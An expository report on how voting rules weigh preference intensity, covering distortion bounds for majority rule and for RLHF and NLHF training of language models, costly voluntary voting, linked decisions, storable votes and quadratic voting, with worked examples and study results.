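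- Fifty people prefer the proposal very slightly, so each gets about 1/2 from either option.
- Fifty people prefer the status quo strongly, so each gets 1 from it and 0 from the proposal.
- The vote is tied, and the tie-break selects the proposal.

The proposal's total welfare is 25 and the status quo's is 75. With one more supporter, the tie-break would be unnecessary, and the ratio of the status quo's welfare to the proposal's would be 2.96.

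No set of utilities can produce a higher ratio. If a share α of voters prefer the winner, the winner gives each of them at least 1/2, so its average welfare is at least α/2. The loser gives each of these voters at most 1/2 and each of the others at most 1, so its average welfare is at most 1 − α/2. The ratio is therefore at most (2 − α)/α. This bound is 3 when the vote is evenly split, 2.33 when the winner has 60% and 1.22 when it has 90%.

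The same formula gives a distortion of 5 for a two-thirds requirement, under which the status quo can survive with the support of just over a third of the voters, and 13 for a unanimity requirement in a committee of seven. Simple majority has the lowest distortion of any threshold because the assumption about utilities treats the two options alike, much like the prior that treats gains and losses alike. A group that expects larger losses than gains has no reason to accept that assumption.

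The figure of 3 also depends on other choices about the scale. If each voter's preferred option is worth 1 and the other can be worth anything from 0 to 1, the distortion of simple majority is 2. If the other option is always worth 0, as in relative utilitarianism, the distortion is 1, because the majority's choice then always maximizes total utility. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility from both options also changes the ratio. If each of the 100 voters gets 1 extra unit from either option, the totals become 125 and 175, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.4. Regret is still 50 units, which makes it a better guide to how much welfare a wrong decision loses.

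A lottery can reduce distortion. Ebadian and colleagues show that when utilities sum to 1, the best lottery has a distortion of 3/2. If 60% of voters prefer the proposal, this lottery adopts it with about 57% probability, and the worst-case ratio is 1.48 instead of the 2.33 that results from adopting it with certainty. Lotteries also reduce the largest possible regret. In Manski's example, adopting the proposal with 27% probability limits expected regret to about 0.09, compared with 0.12 for keeping the status quo. A committee may find it hard to explain why it rejected a proposal by lottery after 60% voted for it.

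(The number 3 also appears in research on *metric distortion*, which is a separate model. There, voters and options are points in a space, and each voter's cost is her distance from the chosen option.)

### AI models trained on human comparisons

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the measure to the training of language models. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of response people prefer. Each answer resembles a yes/no vote, and the paper examines how well a model trained on such votes serves its users on average.

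In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible response. Users don't always choose the response they like better. If a user's utility for one response exceeds her utility for another by d, she chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, applied to each user separately. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Gölz and colleagues use β = 4.6 as an example. At that value, a user choosing between her most and least preferred responses picks the least preferred one 1% of the time. She picks the response she prefers 61% of the time when the two utilities differ by 0.1, and 91% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

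Because of these mistakes, the vote count reflects intensity. People who hardly care split almost evenly, so their votes nearly cancel out, while people who care a lot vote consistently. The count reflects intensity only partly, because doubling the difference from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability of a correct vote only from 91% to 99%.

With only two responses, the size of the resulting loss is easy to derive. Take a user's chance of choosing the response she prefers minus her chance of choosing the other, and divide by her utility difference. The result is close to 2.30 for the mildest preferences and 0.98 for the strongest, so a unit of utility counts up to 2.34 times as much when it belongs to someone who cares little. If a response wins a majority of the choices, the total loss of those who prefer the other response can be at most 2.34 times the total gain of those who prefer the winner.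 The distortion of simple majority is therefore at most 2.34. For any β, the limit is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When there are many possible responses and each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee a lower distortion than this, even with unlimited data. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other response. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from every other. With β = 4.6, every response wins about half its comparisons against every other, so the special response can't be identified from the data. Its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The ratio between these averages approaches 2.34 as the majority's preferences get milder and the minority gets correspondingly smaller.

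The training methods differ in how close they come to this limit:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** fits one score to each response, as though all the comparisons came from a single user, and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is equivalent in this analysis.
- **Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF)** looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons.

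With two responses and no other constraints, both methods reduce to simple majority. With three or more, RLHF favours the response with the highest average win rate against the others, as the Borda rule does in voting theory. Gölz and colleagues put this rule's distortion between roughly β and a multiple of β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper limit to twice the best possible distortion.

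In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Distortion then compares the trained model with the best one within that limit. The table shows the results for β = 4.6.

| Method | No limit on how far the model moves | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 4.69 | Can grow exponentially with β |

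The exponential result comes from a case with three responses. In a version with illustrative numbers, 95% of users get 1 from response C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B, while the other 5% like only B. The starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on training stops it from learning to, so the choice is effectively between A and B. A's average utility is about 0.21 and B's is 0.05, and A would beat B in about 70% of direct comparisons. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores RLHF gives A and B depend mostly on how each does against C. B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 5.1% of the time, so RLHF gives B the higher score and trains the model towards it.

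This failure occurs only when the training data look very different from what the starting model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that when the data match the model's output, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they don't match, distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. RLHF's worst results therefore depend partly on which responses developers ask people to compare, which developers can correct.

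A distortion of 2.34 guarantees the average user at least 43% of the utility that the best possible model would provide. Actual losses can be far smaller than this worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Under NLHF, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08.

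A good average can hide large differences between users, and a popular model isn't necessarily the most useful. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' comparisons of anonymous models, fits the same kind of score as RLHF. When β is large, its top-ranked model could provide little more than 1/β of the average utility of another model on the list.

All these guarantees weaken as people choose more reliably. The best possible distortion rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5 at β = 10 and 10 at β = 20. Brodkey and colleagues note that comparisons stop revealing intensity altogether as β grows without limit. This makes the results less useful to an ordinary committee, whose members have usually thought about the proposal and seldom vote against their own preference by accident.

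Collecting more information from each person can help when surveying more people cannot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. They report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly she feels.

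## When voluntary and costly voting reveals intensity

The rules so far assume that everyone votes. If voting is optional and takes effort, people with little at stake may not bother, so the vote count carries some information about intensity. Krishna and Morgan prove that in a very large election this can be enough for simple majority to choose the option with higher total welfare.

### How turnout can reflect intensity

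In Krishna and Morgan's model, each person knows her own intensity and her own cost of voting, such as the time it takes to reach the polls. Costs vary between people and are unrelated to their preferences. A person votes only if her cost is less than

intensity × the chance that her vote is decisive.

A vote is decisive if it breaks a tie or creates one. A coin toss settles ties, so in either case the vote raises its side's chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

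Suppose costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Among people on the same side, someone who cares twice as much is then twice as likely to vote. Let p be the share of people who support the proposal, d₁ the chance that a vote for it is decisive, and d₂ the chance that a vote against it is decisive. The expected ratio of votes for the proposal to votes against it is

[pG / (1 − p)L] × (d₁/d₂).

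The first part is the supporters' total gain divided by the opponents' total loss. The second part depends on which side is behind. The trailing side is more often one vote short of a tie than one vote ahead, so an extra vote for that side is more likely to matter.

The option with higher total welfare always has the larger expected vote. Suppose instead that the proposal would raise total welfare but its supporters are expected to cast fewer votes than its opponents. The first part of the ratio is above 1 because gains exceed losses, and the second is above 1 because supporters are expected to cast fewer votes. The whole ratio is then above 1, so the supporters' expected vote must be larger, which contradicts the assumption.

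The side with the larger expected vote can still lose by chance, so the theorem is about large elections. As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls towards zero, but the number of votes keeps rising and the expected lead grows faster than the random variation in the count. Only people with voting costs close to zero still vote. Most distributions of costs are nearly even over such a narrow range, so the assumption of evenly spread costs is no longer necessary.

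### Ninety per cent against ten

Suppose 90% of people would each gain 1 from a proposal and the other 10% would each lose 12. For every 100 people, that is a gain of 90 and a loss of 120. Under compulsory voting, the proposal passes by nine to one. If voting is voluntary and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, Krishna and Morgan's equations give approximately these results:

| Electorate | Expected votes for | Expected votes against | Chance that the proposal fails |
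|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 35 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 199 | 241 | 98% |

Each opponent is about 11 times as likely to vote as each supporter. The ratio is slightly below 12 because the supporters are behind, which makes their votes about 10% more likely to be decisive. In the electorate of 10,000, the total cost of voting is about 8 units, while rejecting the proposal saves 3,000.

The weak point is turnout. Only about 440 people in a million vote, far fewer than in any real election.

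### Why a higher threshold counts opponents twice over

Krishna and Morgan also show that simple majority is the only threshold with this property. A two-thirds rule gives opponents' welfare four times the weight of supporters', even though supporters need only twice as many votes as opponents to win.

The extra factor of two comes from turnout. Near the two-thirds threshold, an additional vote in favour can only create or break a tie, while an additional vote against can also turn an outright win into an outright defeat. With 19 votes in favour and 9 against, for example, the proposal passes, but a tenth vote against defeats it. Overall, a vote against is about twice as likely to be decisive, so opponents have twice as much reason to vote. Supporters need a 2:1 lead in votes while turning out at half the rate for the same intensity, so their total gain has to be more than four times the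 opponents' total loss.

If a rule requires votes for and against in the ratio a:b, opponents' welfare counts (a/b)² times as much as supporters'. Under a three-quarters rule, it counts nine times as much. If everyone's preferences are equally strong, a two-thirds rule with voluntary voting requires about 80% of the population to support a proposal, and a three-quarters rule requires 90%.

A group should correct for intensity through either the voting threshold or turnout, but not both. Suppose opponents lose, on average, twice as much as supporters gain. If everyone votes, the right threshold is two-thirds. But if turnout already reflects intensity, that threshold blocks proposals with less than about 89% support in the whole group.

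### Where the theorem fails

In their 2012 draft, Krishna and Morgan state the result for almost any distribution of costs. In the version published in 2015, they allow the size of the electorate to vary a great deal, but they guarantee the result only under conditions on how intensities, costs and electorate sizes are distributed. Without those conditions, the option with lower total welfare can win.

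The result depends partly on how very low voting costs are distributed. Suppose the share of people whose cost is below c is proportional to the square root of c, so that very low costs are especially common. Someone who cares 12 times as much is then only about 3.5 times as likely to vote, and the 90% majority passes its harmful proposal. If the share is proportional to c² instead, intensity counts too heavily, and an opposing 10% who would lose only 4 each could defeat a proposal that brings the other 90% a gain of 1 each.

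Uncertainty about how many people support the proposal also weakens the result. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, opponents care four times as much as supporters, and every level of support is equally likely. Opponents turn out only twice as often as supporters, so in a large electorate the proposal passes if more than two-thirds of people favour it, although it raises total welfare only if more than 80% do. The vote is therefore wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 30% under compulsory voting. Krishna and Morgan prove that the error disappears as this uncertainty becomes small.

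In *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, Myatt (2015) finds that the same kind of uncertainty can produce substantial turnout under reasonable conditions. In his model, the apparent underdog's supporters turn out at a higher rate, which partly offsets the leader's advantage.

Voluntary voting can go wrong even when everyone has the same intensity. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) assumes that some people always vote and the rest all face the same cost of voting. Suppose 600 people favour a proposal, 400 oppose it, and a fifth of each side always votes. The proposal then starts 120 to 80 ahead. If voting costs 2% of what each person has at stake, one possible outcome is that another 80 supporters and 120 opponents vote, which brings both sides to 200 and leaves the result to chance. Nobody has a reason to change her decision, because the chance of casting the deciding vote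 is just high enough to justify the cost.

With these numbers, this kind of outcome is possible when the cost is between roughly 1.4% and 2.6% of the stake. At higher or lower costs, the majority wins. Gersbach and colleagues show that there is always another equilibrium in which the majority wins, so intermediate costs create only a risk of a coin toss.

*Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) shows that simple majority is the only threshold that works whatever the level of support. If the designer knows the likely level of support, however, a range of thresholds yields the same welfare in the limit. For example, if 70% of people favour a proposal and everyone has the same intensity, the squared weights imply that the proposal wins a large election under any threshold below about 60%.

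Faravelli and Man also find that as the electorate grows, every voting rule eventually does worse than choosing the expected majority's option without a vote. In a large electorate, voting is costly and occasionally picks the wrong option, while providing almost no new information. This finding is little help to a group that is voting because it doesn't know which side is larger.

### Why people actually vote

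The theorem depends on people voting because they might decide the result. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) collects estimates of a voter's chance of doing so in the United States. The chance was about 1 in 60 million in the 2008 presidential election, and has been about 1 in 89,000 in elections to the House of Representatives and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative races. In a House election with those odds, someone would have to value the result at $890,000 to justify giving up $10 worth of time to vote.

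Most people who vote must therefore have another reason, such as a sense of duty. Kaplow and Kominers point out that even a little duty overwhelms the effect that Krishna and Morgan rely on. Suppose 1% of people on each side in the earlier electorate of 10,000 vote out of duty. They cast 90 votes for the proposal and 10 against. With a lead that large, nobody else has any real chance of being decisive, so hardly anyone else votes and the harmful proposal passes.

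If duty and costs are unrelated to preferences, the people who vote are a representative sample, and the result is the same as under compulsory voting. If they are related, Kaplow and Kominers prove that turnout can be skewed in any direction. The welfare result can hold again in one case, when people with more at stake also feel a stronger duty to vote.

Even then, high turnout limits how much intensity can affect the result. If 60% of the mild side votes, the intense side's turnout can be at most 1.67 times as high, because it can't exceed 100%. Even if everyone in the 10% minority votes, they can defeat the 90% majority only if fewer than one in nine of the majority vote.

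Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2019), in *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, found some evidence that people with a strong preference for either party are more likely to vote. They used county results from the 2004 US presidential election to estimate preferences and voting costs separately. In their model, higher costs reduce a group's turnout, while stronger preferences make its vote more lopsided.

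But Kawai and colleagues also found that voting costs differed between the two sides. Young, low-income, less-educated and minority citizens had higher costs, and all of these groups except the less-educated tended to prefer the Democrats. Turnout was 55.7% among people who preferred the Democrats and 64.5% among those who preferred the Republicans. The researchers estimate that if voting had cost nothing, the Democrats' share of the two-party vote would have been about 3.7% higher and they would have won the electoral college. Low turnout can mean that people don't care much or that they find it hard to vote, and we can't tell which from the vote count alone.

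The same data give little support to the idea that people respond to their chance of being decisive. People in closely fought states did behave as if their votes mattered more, but the implied difference between any two states was at most a factor of three, far smaller than the difference in the true chances.

Groups can also organise their members' turnout. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* models people who follow the turnout rule that would be best for their side if everyone on that side followed it. The model fits data from Texas liquor referenda well, and better than a simple model in which people vote to express a preference.

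This is encouraging evidence that stakes affect turnout, but group mobilisation doesn't necessarily maximise total welfare. A side that acts together counts the benefit of an extra vote to all its members, which gives large groups an advantage. If voting costs are evenly spread and an extra vote has the same effect for either side, the number of votes a side casts is proportional to its average intensity times the square of its size. In the 90–10 case, the supporters' figure is 90² × 1 = 8,100 and the opponents' is 10² × 12 = 1,200, so the majority wins easily.

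The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect real elections to maximize welfare. Stronger preferences do seem to raise turnout, but so do lower voting costs, a sense of duty and better organisation, and these may favour the side whose victory would produce less total welfare.

### Committees of five to nine

Small committees have the opposite problem from national elections. Each vote is decisive so often that members with little at stake would abstain only if voting had a substantial cost.

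Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018), in *When Costly Voting is Beneficial*, give an example with three voters. One would gain 20 from option A, while the other two would gain 6 each from option B. If voting is free, B wins and total welfare is 12. If voting costs 6, only the first person votes, and total welfare is 20 − 6 = 14. But if the other two would gain 9 each, voting must cost at least 4.5 to keep them away, which is more than the 2 gained by choosing A instead of B.

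The next table applies this idea to committees like the earlier committee of three. Each member is equally likely to have an intensity of 1 or 9. The attendance cost is just high enough to keep away members with an intensity of 1, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Members | Expected welfare if attendance is free | Attendance cost per member | Expected welfare from decisions | Total cost | Net welfare |
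|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.31 | 4.22 | 0.47 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 4.69 | 0.25 | 5.54 | 0.62 | 4.92 |
| 7 | 5.47 | 0.21 | 6.60 | 0.73 | 5.87 |
| 9 | 6.15 | 0.19 | 7.51 | 0.83 | 6.68 |

Decisions improve considerably, but the cost of voting offsets much of the benefit. With very unequal intensities and a perfectly chosen cost, the committee of three only breaks even, and committees of five to nine gain between 5% and 9%. In the committee of seven, halving the cost would bring everyone back to the meeting and reduce net welfare to 4.74, because all seven would now bear it. Doubling the cost would reduce net welfare to 5.13, and both results are worse than with free attendance.

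There may be a case for discouraging attendance even when everyone cares equally. Börgers (2001), in *Costly Voting*, argues that voters ignore the harm their participation does to others by making other votes less likely to be decisive. Chakravarty and colleagues illustrate his model with two people who each gain 1 if their preferred option wins and are equally likely to favour either option. If both vote, total welfare averages 1.5 before costs. If only one votes, she always gets her way and the other does half the time, so the average is still 1.5. The second person's vote adds nothing to total welfare, but it raises her own by 0.25 on average, so she votes whenever voting costs her less than that. Faravelli and Man note that Börgers's result requires both options to have exactly equal expected support.

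On most real committees, attendance is part of the job. Members prepare for the meeting anyway, colleagues notice who is missing, and the committee may need a quorum, which would be hard to reach if half the members usually stayed away, as they do in the table. With everyone present, voting takes almost no effort and the result is an ordinary majority vote, so a committee can't count on turnout to protect an intense minority.

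### Can argument or dissent replace turnout?

Members who always attend can still show how strongly they feel by spending time on an issue. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, describes repeated ballots in papal conclaves, juries and hiring committees as contests of endurance. Waiting takes time, so the people who care most should hold out longest. As with the payments discussed earlier, Kwiek finds this worthwhile only when intensities are sufficiently unequal, because the lost time benefits nobody.

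The time people spend is also an unreliable measure of how much they care, because some find it harder to spare than others. Kwiek's model allows for this by letting members differ in how much they mind the same burden. A busy member with a lot at stake may give up before an idle one who cares little, and a fluent speaker can argue for an hour with less effort than a colleague needs for ten minutes.

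Argument also affects the result less directly than turnout, because mild voters change the count by staying at home, while a member who argues for an hour changes it only if somebody else then votes differently. In Hill's model of elections, candidates sometimes respond to costly political action by proposing a policy that a mild majority opposes, because they want the votes of people who care intensely. A committee member in a mild majority has no such incentive unless she cares about her colleague's welfare or wants support on another issue.

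A written dissent filed after the vote can't affect the decision, but it can help the committee estimate average losses when it next reviews its threshold, especially if it describes effects that others can check. A dissent filed before the vote could have more influence, for example if it triggered a delay or a higher threshold. But the more influence a dissent can have, the more burdensome it has to be to file, so that members with little at stake are discouraged from filing one.

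## Vote budgets, vote prices and linked decisions

If a member can make her opinion count for more without giving anything up, she will always do so. A committee can require her to spend time or money, but both may go to waste, and some members can spare them more easily than others. A committee that votes regularly can instead let a member have more influence on one decision if she accepts less on others, where her colleagues then have more.

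### Marking some decisions as important

In the earlier example of a committee of two, each member has a utility difference of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. If the members vote and toss a coin when they disagree, expected total welfare is 0.75 per proposal. Someone who could see their utility differences could achieve 0.875. The whole gap comes from proposals on which the members disagree and one cares more, because half the time the coin picks the member who cares less.

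*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) shows how the members can close most of this gap by deciding many proposals together. With ten proposals, for example, each member votes on all ten and marks exactly five as important. When the members disagree about a proposal that only one of them has marked, she gets her way. If they disagree about one that both or neither marked, they toss a coin.

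A mark raises a member's chance of getting her way on a proposal from 5/8 to 7/8. That is worth 0.5 to her if her intensity is 2 and 0.25 if it is 1. She would like to mark all ten proposals but has only five marks, so she uses them on the proposals that matter most to her.

The limit sometimes forces her to mislabel proposals. If six proposals matter a lot to her, she has to leave one of them unmarked, and if only four do, she has to mark one that matters little. On average, about 1.2 of her ten labels are wrong.

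The members disagree about five of the ten proposals on average, and in 2.5 of those one member cares more than the other. With separate votes, they get 1.25 of these wrong. With marks, they get about 0.31 wrong, which closes 75% of the gap. The same calculation for other numbers of proposals gives:

| Proposals decided together | Chance of a wrong decision when members disagree and one cares more | Expected welfare per proposal | Share of the gap closed |
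|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate votes) | 50% | 0.750 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.813 | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.828 | 63% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.844 | 75% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.865 | 92% |

In the general version, each member reports an intensity for every proposal, and her reports must match the frequencies the designer expects. If a quarter of utility differences are usually +2, she has to report +2 on a quarter of the proposals. The committee then makes the decisions that would be best if all the reports were true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that reporting as honestly as the limits allow is an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium approaches the full-information result as the number of proposals grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of the paper's bounds, but the theorem still holds.

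In a single decision, exaggerating is free. Here a member who exaggerates on one proposal has to understate her intensity on another.

### Why the decisions must be many, similar and independent

The number of proposals matters because chance variation averages out slowly. With ten proposals, a member has to mislabel at least two about a third of the time. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of proposals, so halving it takes about four times as many.

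The proposals must be similar because the number of marks has to match how often members care strongly. Suppose only one proposal in ten matters a lot to a typical member, but she has five marks. At least four of them will usually go to proposals she hardly cares about, and her colleague can't tell which ones.

Members must also expect about the same amount of disagreement on each proposal. If a member thinks there is only a 20% chance that her colleague will disagree about an important proposal, marking it is worth 0.2 to her. Marking an unimportant proposal with a 50% chance of disagreement is worth 0.25, so she will mark that one instead.

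Independence across proposals prevents long runs of high or low stakes. If a reorganisation makes all ten proposals important to one member and none important to the other, each member still has five marks. Adding more proposals of the same kind won't help. The theorem also assumes that members' preferences are independent of each other, and that the value of one decision to a member doesn't depend on the outcome of another.

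Because every member gets the same number of marks, her marks show only how much she cares about each proposal relative to the others. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider it an advantage that they don't need to compare utility between people. A utilitarian should be more cautious, because a member with more at stake in every decision gets no extra influence. The procedure makes the same equal-stakes assumption as relative utilitarianism, though the assumption is easier to accept over a year of decisions than for a single vote.

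With three or more members, the full procedure is also hard to explain. To prevent collusion, it checks whether members' reports match suspiciously well and replaces those that do with random ones. A real committee would probably prefer the simple version with marks, even though it lacks the same guarantee.

### Storable votes

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes a simpler device for committees that meet repeatedly. Each member receives one vote at every meeting and can cast it or save it for later. Her example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which meets regularly to decide whether to change interest rates.

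Suppose two members meet twice, and each member's intensity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Voting at the first meeting raises a member's chance of getting her way there by 25 percentage points and lowers her chance at the second meeting by the same amount, whatever her colleague does. She doesn't yet know how much the second decision will matter to her, but its expected intensity is 0.5. She should therefore vote at the first meeting if her intensity there is above 0.5, and otherwise save her vote.

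Over the two meetings, each member's expected utility is 0.281, compared with 0.250 under ordinary voting and 0.333 with full information. Saving votes therefore closes 37.5% of the gap. Any shared cutoff strictly between 0 and 1 raises expected welfare, so the members can benefit without calculating the right one.

This system has a weakness at the last meeting, when members cast all the votes they have left. The count then reflects how many votes they saved and doesn't measure how much they care about the final proposal. In a committee of two this does no harm on average, but in a committee of three one member who hardly cares can override the other two.

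Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, calculate how large this problem is for a version with bonus votes. Each member gets one regular vote for every proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there are proposals. Intensities are again uniformly distributed. The table shows the theoretical results on a scale where 100 is the full-information result and 0 is the result of tossing a coin whenever members are not unanimous.

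| Members | Simple majority | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 82.6 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| 7 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 86.3 |

(With two proposals and an odd number of members, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone spreads their votes evenly, which gives the same result as simple majority.)

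Storable votes help even-sized committees largely because they reduce the number of ties. In a committee of six, they close nearly 30% of the gap. Committees of three, five or seven that decide only two or three proposals usually do better with simple majority.

A committee of seven could do better than simple majority, reaching 91.1 with two proposals and 92.3 with three, if its members agreed to spend at most one bonus vote on the first proposal. But individual members would then have a reason to break the agreement.

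Larger groups and longer series of proposals also help. In Casella's simulations of three-member committees, storable votes beat ordinary votes over a long enough series if very strong preferences are less common than mild ones. She adds that members may want to renegotiate the rules as the last meeting approaches, so a committee has to commit to them in advance.

*Qualitative voting*, developed independently by the economist Rafael Hortala-Vallve, gives members a stock of votes to spread freely over a set of issues. A member can concentrate her votes on an early issue and have few left for later ones, whereas Casella's original scheme doesn't let members borrow future votes. Jackson and Sonnenschein's marks are stricter than either scheme because they limit how much voting power anyone can put on one proposal.

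### Storable votes in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues ran 13 main sessions with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA to test whether people could use storable votes well. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. A computer gave each student a random intensity between 1 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money in proportion to that intensity when the vote went their way. Almost every session repeated this sequence of votes 30 times with new groups.

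The average gain in surplus over ordinary votes was 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six. On the scale in the table, this closes about 38% of the gap for groups of two and a fifth of it for groups of six. Groups of three did 3% worse than with ordinary votes, as the theory predicts.

The students cast more votes when they cared more, with few exceptions. Their cutoffs varied widely and usually differed from the theoretical ones, yet the groups earned almost exactly what the theory predicted. This is good evidence that people can use storable votes without difficult calculations. It is weaker evidence about real committees, where members may know each other's preferences and the chair can choose which proposals come up and when.

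Storable votes may also help a group that usually loses. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) argue in *Minorities and Storable Votes* that a minority can concentrate its votes on the issues it considers most important and win occasionally, without lowering total welfare.

### Why quadratic voting squares the price

*Quadratic voting* lets people buy votes on a single proposal. The price of v votes is v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang have analysed the method, as have Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl.

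Let a be a member's intensity, measured in dollars. Suppose each vote she buys raises her chance of getting her way by q, however many she already has. Then v votes are worth qav to her and cost v². An extra vote adds qa to the value and about 2v to the cost, so she stops buying when

v = qa/2.

If q is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to her intensity. The supporters' votes add up to q/2 times their total gain, and the opponents' votes to q/2 times their total loss, so the proposal passes exactly when it raises total welfare. In the 51–49 example at the start of the report, the opponents would cast 245 votes for every 51 cast by the supporters.

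Suppose each vote raises a member's chance of winning by one percentage point. A member with $400 at stake buys two votes for $4, while a member with $1,200 at stake buys six votes for $36.

Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost $5, the first person would buy none, because each is worth only $4 to her. The second would keep buying as long as each vote was worth $12. If v votes cost v³, the number of votes a person bought would be proportional to the square root of intensity, and strong preferences would count for too little.

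Supporters of the method think it could replace much of the protection constitutions now give minorities. Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015) argues that supermajority rules, weighted voting and similar remedies "all badly misfire", for example by causing gridlock or corruption.

### What can go wrong with quadratic voting

Wealth is the most obvious problem. If an extra dollar matters half as much to a rich member as to a poor one, the rich member will buy twice as many votes when the decision affects both members' well-being equally. The outcome then maximises total willingness to pay, which a utilitarian has no reason to equate with total welfare.

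A committee can avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits for several proposals. With 100 credits and intensities of 8 and 6 on two proposals, a member should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which uses 64 + 36 credits. A member with intensities of 4 and 3 should cast the same votes, although she has half as much at stake, so credits give everyone a similar overall say whatever their total stake. Casella and Sanchez derive the general formula. With a budget of one credit, a member's votes on a proposal equal her intensity divided by the square root of the sum of her squared intensities.

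Collusion is a more serious problem than under simple majority, because the same number of votes costs less when several people buy them. Ten votes cost one member $100, but ten members can buy one each for $10 in total. A member who pays nine colleagues a little to vote her way saves most of the $100.

Members can also collude without bribes. Suppose 20 people with the same preference each buy the number of votes that is best for all 20 together. Each counts the benefit to the whole group, so she buys 20 times as many votes as she would alone, and the group has 20 times as much influence as it would without colluding.

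The formula also requires every extra vote to have the same effect, which is rarely true in a small committee. Suppose a member thinks the others are equally likely to favour her side by two votes or oppose it by two. One vote can't change the result, two can create a tie, and three guarantee a win. Under the quadratic price, she buys nothing if she has $15 at stake, but she buys three votes whether she has $21 or $2,100 at stake, so the vote count no longer reflects how much she cares.

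In large groups, the problem is that people have to judge the very small chance that a vote will change the outcome. Casella and Sanchez report Lalley and Weyl's finding that in a large population with independent preferences, almost everyone buys votes in proportion to the strength of their preference, and the outcome maximises total welfare. But in the 2008 US presidential election, the chance that a single vote would be decisive was 1 in 60 million, which makes a vote worth less than two hundredths of a cent to someone with $10,000 at stake. As with turnout, people who buy votes in an election that large probably have reasons other than the chance of changing the outcome.

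Mistakes about this chance affect the outcome only if they differ between the two sides. If supporters think their votes are twice as likely to be decisive as opponents think theirs are, each unit of supporters' welfare counts twice as much as a unit of opponents' welfare. A mistake that both sides share changes everyone's votes by the same proportion, so the outcome stays the same.

### Four California propositions

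Casella and Sanchez's survey, which supplied the earlier estimates of average gains and losses, also compared storable and quadratic votes. After the respondents had divided their 100 points, each of the two groups used a different method:

- **Storable votes.** Each of 306 people had a regular vote on every proposition and one bonus vote to add to any of them.
- **Quadratic votes.** Each of 313 people chose between four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, and one with a weight of 2. Concentrating votes therefore reduced a person's total voting weight from 4 to 2.

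To encourage serious answers, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed.

Neither method changed the result on any of the four propositions. In the quadratic sample, simple majority chose the side with more points every time. In the storable sample, it chose the side with fewer points on immigration, and the bonus votes did not correct this. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that simple majority and storable votes each captured 60.4% of the attainable gain over random decisions in the storable sample.

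One result per sample says little about how the methods usually perform. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each sample, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They used either the votes people had actually cast or various assumptions about how people would vote. With the points as the measure of welfare, the methods closed these shares of the gap:

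| Simulation | Storable votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes, separate samples | 29% | 64% |
| Average of four voting patterns, separate samples | About 48% | About 67% |
| Average of three voting patterns, combined sample | About 45% | About 73% |

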